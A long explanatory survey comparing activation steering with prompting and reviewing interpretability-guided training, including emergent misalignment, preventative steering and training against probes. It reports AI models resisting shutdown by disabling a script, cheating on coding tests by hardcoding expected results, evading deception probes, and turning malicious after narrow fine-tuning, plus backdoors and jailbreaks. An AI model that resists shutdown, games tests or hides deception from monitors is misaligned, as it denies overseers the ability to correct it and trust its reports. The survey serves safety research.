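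Fitted vectors also blur the line between steering and fine-tuning. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. Fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW, which gives

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

For any one input x, fine-tuning that changes a layer's weights by ΔW has the same effect as adding the vector ΔWx to the layer's output. This vector depends on the input, whereas a basic steering vector is always the same. The two methods have about the same effect when ΔWx is nearly constant across the inputs that matter. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) derive a more general correspondence, which holds approximately for small changes, and use it to work out when steering can replicate fine-tuning.

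### How much ability does steering cost?

AxBench grades fluency and instruction-following, but not whether the model still gets facts right. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic had studied such side effects in October 2024 by steering Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views. Within a moderate range of strengths, steering had little effect on the model's abilities. Amplifying a feature for neutrality reduced bias in several social categories. But steering sometimes had unintended effects. For example, a feature related to gender bias also changed the model's bias about age. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, summarise the study as finding unpredictable side effects, less coherent text at extreme strengths, and large differences between features.

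In February 2026, Sprejer and colleagues measured the loss of ability directly. They tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, which turns a request such as "be funny" into a set of SAE feature edits. The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them and optimises how active each should be. The researchers used 14 such requests with 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They asked Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights to reason step by step before answering. Another language model graded the reasoning for the requested behaviour and for coherence.

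On the smaller model, Auto Steer scored higher than a simple prompt for behaviour (3.34 vs. 2.98), but lower for accuracy on the questions (46.3% vs. 66.2%) and coherence (2.24 vs. 4.62 out of 5). Steering harmed the larger model less, although its accuracy was still only 73.4%, compared with 86.9% with the prompt. Steering the small model to be educational had the worst result, reducing accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give.

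Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting offers the best overall balance. However, their prompt raised the behaviour scores by only 0.20 on the small model and 0.02 on the large one, from 2.78 and 3.09 with no request. An intervention that barely changes a model can easily preserve its abilities. The prompt just included the request in the question, and a more careful one might have changed the behaviour more, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

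Auto Steer also chose its own strengths, so the study compares one weak prompt with one strong edit. Testing a range of strengths might have found a setting with somewhat less of the behaviour but much better accuracy. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from formatting, because the researchers counted a reply as wrong if it lacked a valid answer tag. They note, however, that missing tags mostly occurred in incoherent replies. The study is good evidence that this tool, used as supplied, can do serious damage, but weaker evidence for the "fundamental" trade-off that Sprejer and colleagues describe.

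### Broad traits and exact words

Which method works better also depends on how specific the goal is. In March 2026, Xu and colleagues compared prompts and vectors on goals at three levels of detail. For personality, a broad goal might be to express autonomy, a narrower one to express it through self-directed choice, and the narrowest to use the term "self-authored". They rewrote the test questions so their wording wouldn't hint at the goal, and tuned the strength of each vector on separate examples.

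On Gemma 2 9B, prompts averaged 3.10 out of 4 across all the goals, vectors trained with RePS averaged 2.56, and differences of means averaged 1.98. Without steering, the model scored 0.81. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its score only to 3.12, though it helped more on the other two models.

These averages combine results that differ greatly between levels. On the broad personality goals, difference of means scored 3.10, slightly better than the plain prompt's 2.99. On the middle level, the RePS vectors scored 3.48 and beat both kinds of prompt. On exact wording, the plain prompt scored 3.17, RePS scored 2.12, and difference of means scored 0.05, no better than an unsteered model. The pattern was similar for sentiment and features of language, and in the Qwen and Llama models.

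Adding a steering vector at every token suits a mood or an attitude, which affects the whole reply. But the term "self-authored" should appear only once or twice, in the right places. Weak steering towards the term might never produce it, and strong steering would produce it repeatedly. With a prompt, the model can use the term where it fits.

A vector may therefore work as well as a prompt for making the tone warmer, but these results strongly suggest that a prompt is better for producing a legal disclaimer in fixed wording.

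### Copying a prompt's effect token by token

Heyman and Vandeputte asked in May 2026 what a prompt does to the activations that an ordinary steering vector doesn't. They had a model write a reply with a steering prompt, such as one that asks for sycophancy. They then ran the same reply through the model again without the prompt and subtracted the activations:

effect of the prompt at token i = activation with the prompt − activation without it

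In the toy network, the activation at one token might be (3.8, 3.4, 0) with a prompt for French and (2, 1, 0) without it. The difference is 3v, where v is the direction for French. At the next token, the difference might be only 0.1v. Adding a fixed steering vector equal to the average, about 1.5v, would change the activation too little at the first token and too much at the second.

In the real models too, the prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. When Heyman and Vandeputte steered a small Llama model towards sycophancy at a single layer, the steered activations at that layer were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were. Later layers partly corrected this.

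They therefore let the strength depend on the activation h:

h′ = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b form a simple probe that sets how strongly the vector is applied at each token. The developer can still change the overall strength α. Training adjusts z, w and b until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. Heyman and Vandeputte tried this at one layer and at every layer at once.

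To compare the methods fairly, they adjusted the strength of each until its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, and then measured how clearly the replies showed three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The average scores, out of 100, were:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
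| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Varying the steering strength at a single layer helped a lot but didn't match the prompt. Steering with vectors fitted at every layer beat the prompt in most cases, and a fixed strength did nearly as well as a varying one. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model itself moves the effect to the right tokens in later layers.

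The version with varying strength at every layer also beat prompting on AxBench, by 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and by 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger. On the smaller model, the steered replies expressed the concept better but answered the question noticeably less well, a loss that is again not visible in the combined score.

Prompts worked better than steering on instructions about format. On Gemma 2 9B, the prompt succeeded 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. Five of the twelve types of instruction contain a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector cannot express. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out these five types, their best steering method beat the prompt on three of four models.

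The steering methods that beat prompting still depend on prompts. For the personality traits, a prompt produced all the training examples, and the researchers removed those where the prompt had failed or the text was incoherent. The steering method learned only from the prompt's successes, which is one possible reason it did better than the prompt. For AxBench, a more capable language model wrote the example replies, so the fitted methods had help that the prompted Gemma model lacked. The results are just as useful to a developer, but the method needs a good prompt or a stronger model to begin with. It also didn't require anyone to explain sycophancy beforehand.

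### Neurons that need no training

The formula for varying strength has the same form as a simple neuron. A model already contains a huge number of neurons, so one of them might do the job without any training.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested steering with single neurons, after arguing that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to find a neuron for a given concept, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of it, and the words that the Jacobian lens associates with its output. They then steered with the fixed vector that the neuron adds. In open models, this changed behaviour about as well as trained methods.

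This differs from the results for SAE features in AxBench, although both methods choose a component by its description. The search may explain some of the difference, because Shone and Dunlap considered what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. Arad and colleagues had found that selecting SAE features by their effect on the output made a large difference. A method can also match trained steering vectors and still fall short of a good prompt.

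Neurons were less successful as detectors. They were generally better at finding harmful text than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are most attractive when a developer has no such examples, perhaps because the problem is new.

Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons before and after fine-tuning to see what the training had changed. Some of their test models had backdoors, so they misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and others had emergent misalignment. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the weights. Prompting is a poor substitute for this comparison because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never type it.

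They then examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about computer security. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, much as facts often survive being edited with ROME. The models did worse on the questions, so an ordinary test of their answers would have counted the forgetting as successful.

### What steering can do that a prompt can't

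A prompt is part of the text the model reads, so a user can argue against it or tell the model to ignore it. Heyman and Vandeputte mention this weakness as a reason to steer activations, though their benchmarks contain no such attacks. Wu and colleagues tested it in their second paper of 2025 by training models to avoid a concept and then using jailbreaks to try to make them mention it. The attacks defeated prompts, but steering with RePS withstood them. This is the best-supported advantage of steering over prompting, but it applies only to attacks through the text. A user who can download the model can simply run it without the vector.

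Steering also has a strength that developers can adjust, which Heyman and Vandeputte used to match the coherence of different methods. However, small changes in strength may not produce small changes in a reply. In Sprejer and colleagues' experiment, behaviour scores clustered at 1 and 5 with every method, so a reply usually showed the requested behaviour either fully or not at all. Changing the strength may mostly change how often the behaviour appears. That would help a developer who wants fewer flattering replies, but not one who wants each reply to be slightly less flattering.

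*On representation steering* calculates that adding a steering vector to a typical model with 7 billion weights increases the computation needed to run it by about 0.00019%, whether the conversation has 512 tokens or 4,096. The vector also takes up no room in the prompt. The percentage is a calculation rather than a timing, and it leaves out the work of finding the vector. For most small changes, finding the vector will take more work than adding a few sentences to a system prompt.

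Developers can also use prompting and steering together. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of format instructions, combining the prompt with a varying push at one layer raised success from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral 7B, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5. On Gemma 2 9B, success rose from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. Using a prompt with Auto Steer was less reliable. In Sprejer and colleagues' tests, the combination produced the strongest behaviour on the small Llama model, but on the large one it changed behaviour less than steering alone. On both models, it was much less accurate than the prompt alone.

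## Can knowledge of internal concepts shape what a model learns?

Unlike prompts and steering vectors, training changes a model's weights. Some researchers use internal concepts during training because a model often learns more from its examples than the developer meant to teach.

### A narrow lesson with a broad effect

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a case of emergent misalignment.

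In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on wrong advice in eight areas, such as health and personal finance. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, although it gives the model only a score for each answer. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the researchers suspect that training strengthened something the model already represented.

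To find features that control misalignment, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after the bad fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 features that had become more active. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest of the ten features was one named "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm.

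These features suggest an explanation. A model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. Villains are more likely than other characters to write insecure code, so imitating them more strongly reduces the model's error on the new examples. The model then picks up villains' other habits too.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features raised misalignment in well-behaved models to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

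The toxic persona feature can also give early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The feature became clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The model misbehaved only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. A developer relying on the test alone would have approved datasets that were already changing the model's character.

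The misaligned model was easy to repair. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But this was ordinary training that didn't use the feature. Knowledge of internal concepts helped explain the misalignment and give early warning of it. Both were easier here because the researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after a short fine-tuning run.

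### Choosing what to learn from each example

Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes looking for unwanted lessons at every step of training. Its author, Thomas McGrath, wants developers to see what each example would teach a model and then select the parts they want. He calls this intentional design.

His example is a text in which the model solves simple maths problems while talking like a pirate. After training on many such texts, the model is better at maths but always talks like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, McGrath gives every SAE feature a score:

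score = average over tokens of f × (d · g)

Here f is the feature's activity at a token and d is the feature's direction. The vector g comes from the gradient, which training calculates anyway. In the calculation below, g points in the direction that moving the activation would reduce the model's error fastest, so a positive score means training would strengthen the feature.

Suppose that pirate speech has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), maths has the direction (0, 0, 1), and the text consists of two tokens:

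| Token | g | Pirate activity × (d · g) | Maths activity × (d · g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arr" | (1, 1, 0) | 5 × 1.4 = 7 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| "12" | (0, 0, 3) | 0 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Average | | 3.5 | 3 |

A model would learn slightly more pirate speech than maths from this text. In McGrath's real example, the list also contained features for encouragement and for phrases that begin with "So". A developer could read the labels, keep maths and reject pirate speech. McGrath also suggests having a language model make this choice for every example, guided by a set of written principles.

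He admits that the pirate problem has simpler solutions, such as writing the same maths answers in plain English, but his approach needs no new examples. However, the score is always zero for a feature that is inactive on a text, even if g points straight towards it. The labels also have to be right, and SAE labels often describe what activates a feature better than they describe its effect.

### Why deleting a direction fails

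Once a developer has identified the pirate direction v, the obvious next step is to delete it from the gradient:

g′ = g − (g · v)v

For "Arr", this gives (1, 1, 0) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.16, −0.12, 0), or 0.2 × (0.8, −0.6, 0). McGrath reports that this subtraction fails to prevent pirate speech, because the examples still reward it and the model learns another way to produce it. In the toy example, if later layers can also turn the remaining direction, (0.8, −0.6, 0), into pirate words, training will keep strengthening it until the model talks like a pirate.

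Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested deletion with a more worrying trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers that recommend manipulation and cruelty, and a language model graded the result from 0 to 100 for how evil it was. During training, they changed the part of the gradient that lay along a direction for "evil":

| Gradient along the "evil" direction | Evil score after one pass through the data |
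|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 |
| Deleted | 89.6 |
| Forced to weaken the trait | 0.5 |
| Forced to strengthen the trait | 96.1 |

Deleting the gradient's component along the trait's direction did almost nothing, but reversing that component prevented the model from learning the trait. The same changes along a random direction had little effect. Training on harmless answers while forcing the gradient to strengthen the trait raised the evil score to 97.7.

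However, a developer can't simply use the forced version. Strengthening the trait this way lowered the coherence of the model's answers from 89.4 to 31.0, and forcing the gradient in either direction for more than one pass made the text collapse.

Another option is to penalize changes to the responsible features. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) fine-tunes a model once to find which SAE features cause emergent misalignment, then repeats the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing them in the harmful direction. Misalignment can return with prolonged training. McGrath's argument would lead us to expect this, since the penalty doesn't remove the reason for learning the trait.

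### Supplying the trait during training

Preventative steering removes that reason. It uses persona vectors, the directions for character traits from Anthropic's *Persona vectors*. The "evil" vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it answers under instructions to be evil and when it answers under instructions to be good. Researchers add this vector to the model's activations while fine-tuning it on the risky examples, and stop adding it when training ends.

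Adding the evil direction to a model's activations during training can protect the model from becoming more evil. Suppose the bad examples are easiest to fit when activations have a component of 4 along this direction, and the model's own component is 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model's own component is 4. If the developer adds 4 during training, the model's own component can stay at 0. If the developer adds 6, training pushes it to −2, and the model ends up with less of the trait than it had at the start.

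Grant and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on the evil answers raised the model's own component along the direction by 5.7, while fine-tuning with preventative steering lowered it by 7.0. After training on moderately evil examples, the model's evil score was 1.3 with steering and 34.3 without it. After training on strongly evil examples, the score was 33.3 with steering and 91.7 without it. The 33.3 suggests that the model can learn some of the trait without using this direction.

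Stronger steering protects a model better, but it also interferes with learning other things. The researchers wrote the evil answers in capital letters to test whether a steered model would still learn this harmless habit. Without steering, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals. With the vector at a strength of 2, this fell to 50.8%. At higher strengths, steering prevented nearly all of the evil behaviour, but the model hardly learned to use capitals either.

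Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method on bad code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, it reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average. It didn't impair fine-tuning on harmless tasks such as answering questions in Faroese. But on three of the four bad datasets, the model also learned much less of the narrow behaviour in the examples, which suggests that the vector blocks more than the spread of that behaviour to other topics. After training on bad legal advice, for instance, the model gave such advice in 3.9% of cases instead of 22.7%.

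The method failed in reinforcement learning. Without the vector, training on maths problems raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector added at a strength of 1, accuracy was 66.0% after training, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38.3%. This is probably because the model learns from answers it writes itself, and the vector distorts those answers.

A developer can get some of the protection without looking inside the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", used only during training, almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from three datasets. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests on the 7-billion-weight model, a similar instruction helped only modestly. They got the best overall results by mixing carefully selected good examples into the training data, which reduced emergent misalignment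 by 94.3% while still letting the model learn the narrow task.

Preventative steering works better than instructions when a model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues took a strongly evil model and trained it further on evil examples. Its final evil score was 61.0 points lower with preventative steering than with no defence, but only 0.7 points lower with instructions drawn from a set of three.

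They could also partly predict which vectors would work by measuring, before training, whether a vector for one trait reversed the gradient along the direction for another. Based on these measurements, the "evil" vector should protect against sycophancy but the "sycophantic" vector should not protect against evil, and both predictions were correct. The test isn't fully reliable, since a vector for hallucination strongly reversed the gradient but lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

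### Removing or confining a concept

In concept ablation fine-tuning, the developer removes an unwanted concept's direction from the model's activations during training, so later layers can't use it to predict the next word. Deleting the direction only from the gradient would leave it in the activations for later layers to use. After training, the developer switches the ablation off. The method depends on finding all the important directions for the concept, since the model can still learn to use any that remain.

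Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, contrast this all-or-nothing removal with their approach, which adjusts how much a concept contributes to the training signal. They treat it as one of several ways to "explain away" a concept, so that the model has no reason to learn it from the examples.

Gradient routing controls where in the network a lesson ends up. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a mask that multiplies the gradient at chosen places, usually by 1 or 0, depending on the example:

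weight update = mask for this example × normal weight update

Suppose a developer reserves 10 of a layer's 100 neurons for pirate speech. On pirate texts, the mask is 1 for these ten neurons and 0 for the other 90, so training updates only those ten. After training, the developer can delete the ten neurons and keep the rest of the layer. The masks can also differ between tokens, so "Arr" could update the ten neurons while "12" updates the other 90.

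With this method, the developer decides in advance where a concept will go, so nobody has to find it in the model first. But someone has to label the data, and the developer doesn't control where the model stores a lesson that nobody thought to label. Emergent misalignment is a hard case because a developer who labelled the examples "insecure code" might not expect them to teach the model to be malicious.

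### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Bhalla and colleagues looked for unexpected things a model could learn from preference data. Each item in this data consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. If the preferred answers happen to contain more emoji, the model may learn to use emoji.

Before training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, the researchers grouped SAE features that tend to be active together and measured how much more often each group appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They predicted that training would strengthen the groups with the largest differences, then compared the model's answers before and after training. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each group changed (R² = 0.9). They explained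 58% for lessons that apply only to certain kinds of prompt, partly because some of these prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The high figure shows that the researchers could forecast changes in feature activity, but it doesn't show that the features were labeled correctly, because the same features were used to make the prediction and to measure the result. An ordinary safety test provides a separate check. The features had indicated that some preferred answers in Dolci comply with unsafe requests, and the model scored lower for safety after training. It also became more willing to go along with users' speculative ideas about physics.

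Once a developer has found an unwanted lesson, one way to remove it is to change the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s is a probe's or feature's score for the unwanted concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a heavily formatted answer has a reward of 5 and a formatting score of 3, and a plain answer has a reward of 4 and a formatting score of 0. With λ = 1, the corrected rewards are 2 and 4, so training now favours the plain answer.

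To compare this with other methods, the researchers added a trait to 5% of the training data. They tried overconfidence, formality, cheerfulness, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of mentioning goblins like the one OpenAI traced in its own models. Correcting the reward, steering during training and inoculation prompts all substantially reduced the traits. Deleting individual words from the training signal worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which don't depend on particular words. But it worked well against excessive formatting in Dolci itself, where it and correcting the reward were the most consistent methods.

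This is the closest anyone has come to testing McGrath's proposal on a realistic dataset. McGrath envisages choosing lessons separately for each example, but here the developer chooses among them for the whole dataset.

### A probe as the reward

A developer can use a concept as the reward, rather than remove a concept from the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire did this to make Gemma-3-12B-IT state fewer false facts.

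Checking a long answer is expensive because a capable model has to look up every claim on the web. Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro do this for a limited set of answers, then used its verdicts to train probes on Gemma's activations. One probe finds factual claims, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning makes good ones more likely. Calculating the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

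The probes that provide the reward read activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as that copy processes text written by the Gemma being trained. The model being trained can therefore affect the probes only through its text, and can't raise its reward by changing how it represents a falsehood internally.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. This consists of:

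- **10 percentage points** from the trained model making fewer false claims without any help.
- **35 points** from inserting its retractions and corrections while it was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful.
- **13 points** from the false claims that these retractions and corrections resolved.

Most of the improvement therefore depends on running the probes while the model is in use and on picking the best of 32 attempts at each correction. A developer who used only the new weights would get the 10% reduction. The original Gemma, without this training, also made about 31% fewer false claims when the researchers ran it with the alarm probe and inserted its corrections.

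The model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, almost the same as the original's 63.6, so it didn't get its 10% by saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little, with the largest drop on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini both provided the labels for the probes and judged the final result, which weakens the evaluation because training may have taught Gemma to share some of Gemini's mistakes. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

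### Does training against a probe teach evasion?

Many safety researchers object to using interpretability tools in training at all. If training penalizes a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by representing deception in a way that the probe misses. In the second case, the developer would no longer have a working detector and would wrongly believe the model was safe.

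In the forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability*, critics call this "The Most Forbidden Technique". One participant notes that McGrath's proposal differs from punishing bad thoughts, because it divides the gradient into meaningful parts and chooses among them. Another replies that this helps only if people understand all the parts, since the pressure to learn the unwanted behaviour will move into the parts they don't understand. The failed deletions support this reply. A third participant defends the general idea with the example of human compassion. It seems to depend on rewards triggered by internal beliefs about a friend's happiness, yet it doesn't disappear with age.

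Experiments show that models can learn to evade a probe used in training, but that this can be prevented. *The Obfuscation Atlas* used programming tasks where models naturally learn to cheat by writing code that contains the expected test results. When training penalised deception detected by a probe, some models changed their activations so that the probe no longer recognised it. Others wrote justifications for the cheating that got past the probe. Combining the probe penalty with a strong penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities could prevent both.

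That safeguard can make learning harder. Kaczér and colleagues used the same kind of penalty while teaching a model algebra with the meanings of the symbols swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, while fine-tuning with the penalty reached 0% or 1%. The penalty didn't prevent the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, so how much it hinders learning depends on how far the new task is from what the model already does.

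How a probe is used in training also matters. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared using a probe in preference training and in supervised fine-tuning. Other probes could still detect toxicity after preference training, but detection got worse after supervised fine-tuning. The results don't show whether preference training removed toxic reasoning or only stopped the model from expressing it.

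In Goodfire's hallucination work, the reward probes gave equally good results when run on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's. Gemini's web searches also confirmed that the model made fewer false claims, so it had not simply learned to evade the probes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training could change this. Factual errors are also easier to target than deliberate deception, because Gemini can look up facts but has no comparable way to check a model's intentions.

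McGrath wants developers to keep some interpretability tools out of training and use them only for testing. Tools used in training have to run on every example, so they need to take little compute, as SAEs do. A final test can use slower tools, such as language models that answer questions about activations. Keeping some tools for testing would help most if the tools fail in different ways. McGrath concedes that many successful tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, so a model that evades one might also evade another. According to *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam, Goodfire accepts that its techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet.

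### Building the concepts in

All of these methods start with a model whose concepts researchers have to discover. Guide Labs instead built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that has named concepts from the beginning. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained it.

The researchers first built a list of concepts. A language model read 6.6 million documents, split into 44 million short pieces, and described each piece with tags such as "video-games" or "technical". The researchers grouped and cleaned up the resulting tags, about 500 million in total, to get more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to find these concepts in new text and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of training data.

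The model has an extra component just before its output, through which its predictions have to pass. The score for each possible next word y is a sum:

score(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + φ₃(y) + … + ρ(y)

Each φ is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is whatever the concepts don't account for. Suppose the word "treasure" gets 2 from pirates, 1.5 from money, −0.5 from arithmetic and 1 from the remainder. The total is 4, and removing the pirate concept's contribution lowers it to exactly 2. A developer can calculate this before making the change, whereas the effect of changing an SAE feature in the middle of an ordinary model depends on what the later layers do with it.

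An exact sum is useless if most of it comes from the remainder or the concepts are misnamed. Training therefore includes penalties that align each concept with its labels and keep the remainder small. Madsen and colleagues point out that a concept named "sports", for example, could still contain hidden information about gender. Its reported contribution would be correct, but a person reading the name would misunderstand it. The labels are also fairly loose, because the researchers' quality check accepted a concept if it was at least minimally present in the text.

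Unlike most chatbots, Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to produce text by filling in hidden words. Researchers can therefore measure how much an input word mattered by hiding it and comparing the model's scores with and without it. An ordinary model isn't trained on text with hidden words, so the same comparison may not reveal much.

The researchers trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differed in design and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts. A better test comes from smaller models that the researchers trained with and without the concept component, using amounts of computing power that spanned a thousandfold range. The component caused a small loss that didn't grow with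 scale. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. The component makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's weights, and the researchers calculate that this would fall below 1% in the largest models.

The guarantee covers only the last step. The sum shows exactly how much "pirates" contributed to the next word, but not why the earlier layers activated "pirates", because those layers are still an ordinary opaque network. A developer could suppress the concept of deception in the output without knowing whether the earlier layers still compute a deceptive plan and express it through other concepts or the remainder.

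## Is deeper understanding needed, or are trial and error and simple tools enough?

Explanations of how networks work have a mixed record as a guide to steering them, and researchers draw different conclusions from this. Some still want to explain networks completely. Others want only as much understanding as a particular problem requires. A third group doubts that reducing a network to its mechanisms will ever be worth the effort.

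### The case for explaining everything

The ambitious goal goes back at least to 2021, when Elhage and colleagues described mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering. In a passage that testingthewaters quotes, they compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this would help explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate those of future models.

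The main argument for completeness is that failures can arise in whatever an explanation leaves out. Suppose an auditor has explained 95% of a model's features and found none involved in planning sabotage. If the planning happens in the other 5%, the audit gives false reassurance. Even a small unexplained part could matter a great deal. In Anthropic's swaps with the Jacobian lens, a small part of each activation affected the answer far more than the rest did.

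Developers can put filters on a model, but they learn of a particular jailbreak only when someone finds it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that looking inside models might allow developers to block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge a model has. It might also let them set firm limits on a model's behaviour, which they can't currently do, and so open up uses where a few mistakes would be very harmful, such as some financial work. Testing can't prove that a limit holds for every input, but a complete description of the mechanism could in principle.

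Nobody has come close to such a description of a large model. The closest example is still Neel Nanda and colleagues' account of how a one-layer network does modular addition. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

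Recent work on single neurons gives some new hope to researchers who want a deeper understanding of neural networks, since a network made of readable parts should be easier to reverse-engineer. But knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of active neurons combine to produce a word.

### Solving one problem at a time

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out its alternative in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team argues that researchers should start from a real safety problem and find a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that tracks progress on that problem. Researchers should then try the simplest method that might work, and move on to elaborate ones only if it fails.

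The team bases its argument partly on its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations from few features. The accuracy improved, but nobody could say what a given error meant in practice. The team learned more from concrete tasks, such as the detection test in which SAEs did worse than simple probes. It concluded that SAEs are good at finding things nobody was looking for, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it instead.

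Their best example of a simple method concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that this apparent self-preservation was simply confusion, because the model could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

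This properly tested the explanation, because the model could have kept disabling the script. But the test relied on the model's written reasoning being a fair guide to what it was doing, and researchers would need another method for a model that hid its motives.

How much understanding is needed depends on the claim being made. Saying that a model would never sabotage its developers is a claim about every possible input, so an explanation with gaps can't support it. Saying that the model introduced a particular security flaw by mistake rather than out of malice is a claim about one event, and incomplete evidence can settle it. Google DeepMind's team makes this distinction in a companion post, saying it aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". The team considers interpretability good at producing unexpected insights but weak at being complete or precise, which is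 a notable limitation for anyone who hopes to steer models precisely.

Optimising for a proxy task can make it useless. The DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team recommends attacking one's own proxies regularly, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly sympathetic review, objects that the team doesn't say who should do this, when or how.

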